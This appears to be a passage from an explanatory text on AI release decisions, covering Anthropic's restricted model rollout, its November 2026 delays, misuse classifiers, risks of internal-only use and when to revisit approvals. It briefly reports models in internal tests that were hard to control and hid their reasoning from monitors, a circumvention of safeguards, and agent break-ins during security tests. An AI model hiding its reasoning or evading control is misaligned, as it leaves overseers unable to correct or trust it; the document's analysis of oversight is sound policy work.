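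The safeguards seem to hinder honest users only slightly in some kinds of work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The safeguards surely hinder a security worker more if that person's whole job is in the restricted area.

Stratechery's commentary *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* says that someone apparently got round Fable's protections shortly after its release, but still considers the cautious introduction justified. Anthropic also temporarily lost control over who could use Mythos 5. US export controls made the model unavailable, and the company later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

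It is hard to say how much the four months of restriction achieved, because nobody can compare 2026 with a year in which Anthropic released the model at once. The best argument for the restriction is that the partners maintain software used by billions of people. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who never had access to Mythos. But the advantage was temporary. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that by October, Anthropic itself said Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

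### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that disclosed three separate delays. Some headlines merged them.

| What Anthropic delayed | Reason |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The misuse classifiers weren't good enough |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Testing wasn't finished, and monitoring and controls needed strengthening |
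| Start of training for the next generation, from November to January | Better protection of the weights, and better alignment |

Misuse classifiers are programs that screen requests to a model and the model's answers for signs of harmful use. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that these classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

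A classifier that was good enough for one model can be too weak for the next, even if it still catches the same share of misuse. Suppose it misses 1% of attempts, and a new model makes each successful attempt ten times as harmful. To keep the expected harm the same, the classifier would have to miss no more than 0.1%. If twice as many people also try to misuse the new model, the limit falls to 0.05%.

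*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. The decision about the classifiers follows from this view, because Anthropic treated the weak safeguard as a reason to wait, regardless of the model's intended use. But the passage Johnson quotes contains no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far short the classifiers fell or what result would end the pause.

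Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay in training, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" when leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

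Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened that day, so investors didn't seem worried. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of caution, especially since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend. The company also had something to gain from announcing a delay, because several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with it.

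Some employees doubt that a delay will be enough. Six days before the essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could ever be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who described models that were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

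Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist. But the sources know things about unreleased models that outsiders can't check. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### Why keeping a model internal leaves risks

One proposal in the debate Mills describes is for companies to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. This would keep the models away from most fraudsters and teenagers, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

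A thief could steal an internal model's weights, which would make it close to an open model even though no one had decided to release it. Constantin says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure shows both a serious effort and how many vulnerabilities a large company can have.

Employees can misuse an AI model too, and they may have access to versions with fewer safeguards. At the clothes shop, an employee testing the text box could try it on a customer's photo. For this reason, the shop's decision allows only photos of hired models, and the shop should keep customers' pictures on a system that the testers can't open.

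An AI agent can also cause harm without anyone misusing it, as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 showed. Companies use their best models to write code and run experiments, so a model that nobody outside the company can use may still have access to valuable systems for thousands of hours a day.

A company can also use a withheld model to build a stronger one. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Fourteen days is enough for some extra tests, but probably not for studying how a model behaves over months of work.

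*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors should examine companies' internal use of AI, their security and how they make safety decisions, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. Amodei's proposals for a federal law also include a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally. A developer that chooses internal use should therefore treat it as a release to its own staff, with monitoring, limits on access and a way to stop the model.

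### What restriction costs

Restricting a model keeps it from people who would use it well. A security team at a small hospital needs to find flaws in its software as much as Microsoft does, but it was unlikely to be among the first Glasswing partners. Repairs by the large partners help the hospital only where it uses their products, not with a program a local firm wrote for it ten years ago. Anthropic now partly addresses this by letting security teams apply for advanced abilities, though a small team may lack the time or documents to pass the checks.

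Vetted users also depend on the developer and its government for continued access. The power to withdraw a tool helps protect against misuse, but it puts legitimate users at risk of losing the tool too. When export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, defenders who relied on it had to do without, though anyone who had downloaded an equally good open model could have kept working.

Outside researchers can't properly check a model without being able to use it. Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, but readers had to trust the company's description of its own tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. They propose audits with access to confidential material, at four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company,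 but nobody yet has the technical means to do this.

Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. This partly addresses the objection, because these evaluators can see much more than a customer can. But there are still few of them, and Anthropic decides who gets access.

Restricting release can also concentrate power. If the strongest models stay inside two or three companies, those companies can do research, write software and find flaws in other people's systems at a level no one else can match. People also can't prepare for abilities they have never seen, and *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand and respond.

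A company can reduce this problem without publishing a model's weights. It can describe the model's abilities, give independent researchers access, and sell limited products based on it. Some of the people Mills spoke to prefer selling limited products. This would spread some of the benefits, but the company would still choose who gets them and on what terms.

Another argument against holding a model back is that rivals may release similar ones anyway, so a careful company gives up its influence and the dangerous ability still spreads. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos, and GLM-5.3 nearly caught up within months.

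The delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it. Suppose defenders can repair 100 serious flaws a week with a restricted model. A four-month head start lets them repair about 1,700 before attackers get an equally good model. If they repair only ten a week, they fix about 170, and the restriction helps much less. A developer considering a delay should therefore ask what will change before it ends.

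Rivals sometimes follow each other's cautious practices. Z.AI, for example, gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3. Amodei believes that responsible practices spread because recruits and customers ask for them, but admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. There is some evidence for both claims, since careful access for security workers has become more common and rivals still quickly match each other's breakthroughs.

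### When to reopen a decision

A release decision depends on facts that can change. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the affected parts of a model again whenever there is a material change in any of these:

- the training data
- the methods used to refine the model after its main training
- the model's architecture
- its use of tools and its abilities as an agent
- the form of release

Retraining the clothes shop's model on swimwear would change the training data, and licensing the editor to retailers would change the form of release. Connecting the editor to a program that finds people's photos online would change its tools, so the shop would have to test the two together even though the model was the same.

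The developer usually controls all five changes while it runs the model itself. Other changes happen outside the company, and the developer can easily miss them because nobody at the company has done anything new.

Observed misuse is the clearest evidence that a risk estimate was wrong. The shop expected about one harmful picture per 100,000 customers. Suppose it confirms three among the first 20,000. If its estimate were right, the chance of seeing three or more that early would be roughly one in 900, so the shop should conclude that the estimate was wrong and suspend uploads while it finds out why. An absence of complaints would be weaker evidence that the risk is low, since most victims may never learn where a picture came from.

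Cheaper access can change the risk just as much. On AISI's hardest simulated network, the fall in cost from $429 to $168 per run would let a criminal with $5,000 make 29 attempts instead of 11. Falling computing costs also let more people retrain large open-weight models, so a skilled hobbyist may gain an ability that once required a professional team.

The baseline can move in either direction. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, keeping access restricted may prevent less harm, and the developer might reasonably widen it. If software companies repair the flaws that a model is good at finding, the model becomes less dangerous even though it hasn't changed. But if a popular rival closes its service, people who misused it may move to the developer's service, and the developer should then check whether its safeguards can handle the added misuse.

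When an open-weight model turns out to be too dangerous, Tse and colleagues recommend measures across the ecosystem. The developer can warn people, ask hosting sites to remove harmful versions, and help defenders prepare. It can also decide differently about releasing its next model.

Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to list its assumptions, and its findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Developers could write release decisions the same way. The shop's approval might read: "The editor works only with catalogue garments, has no text box, and allows each account at most three suspicious requests. This approval ends on 1 June, or earlier if any of these conditions changes or we confirm that the editor has produced a nude picture of a real person. Anna can switch the editor off without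 asking anyone."
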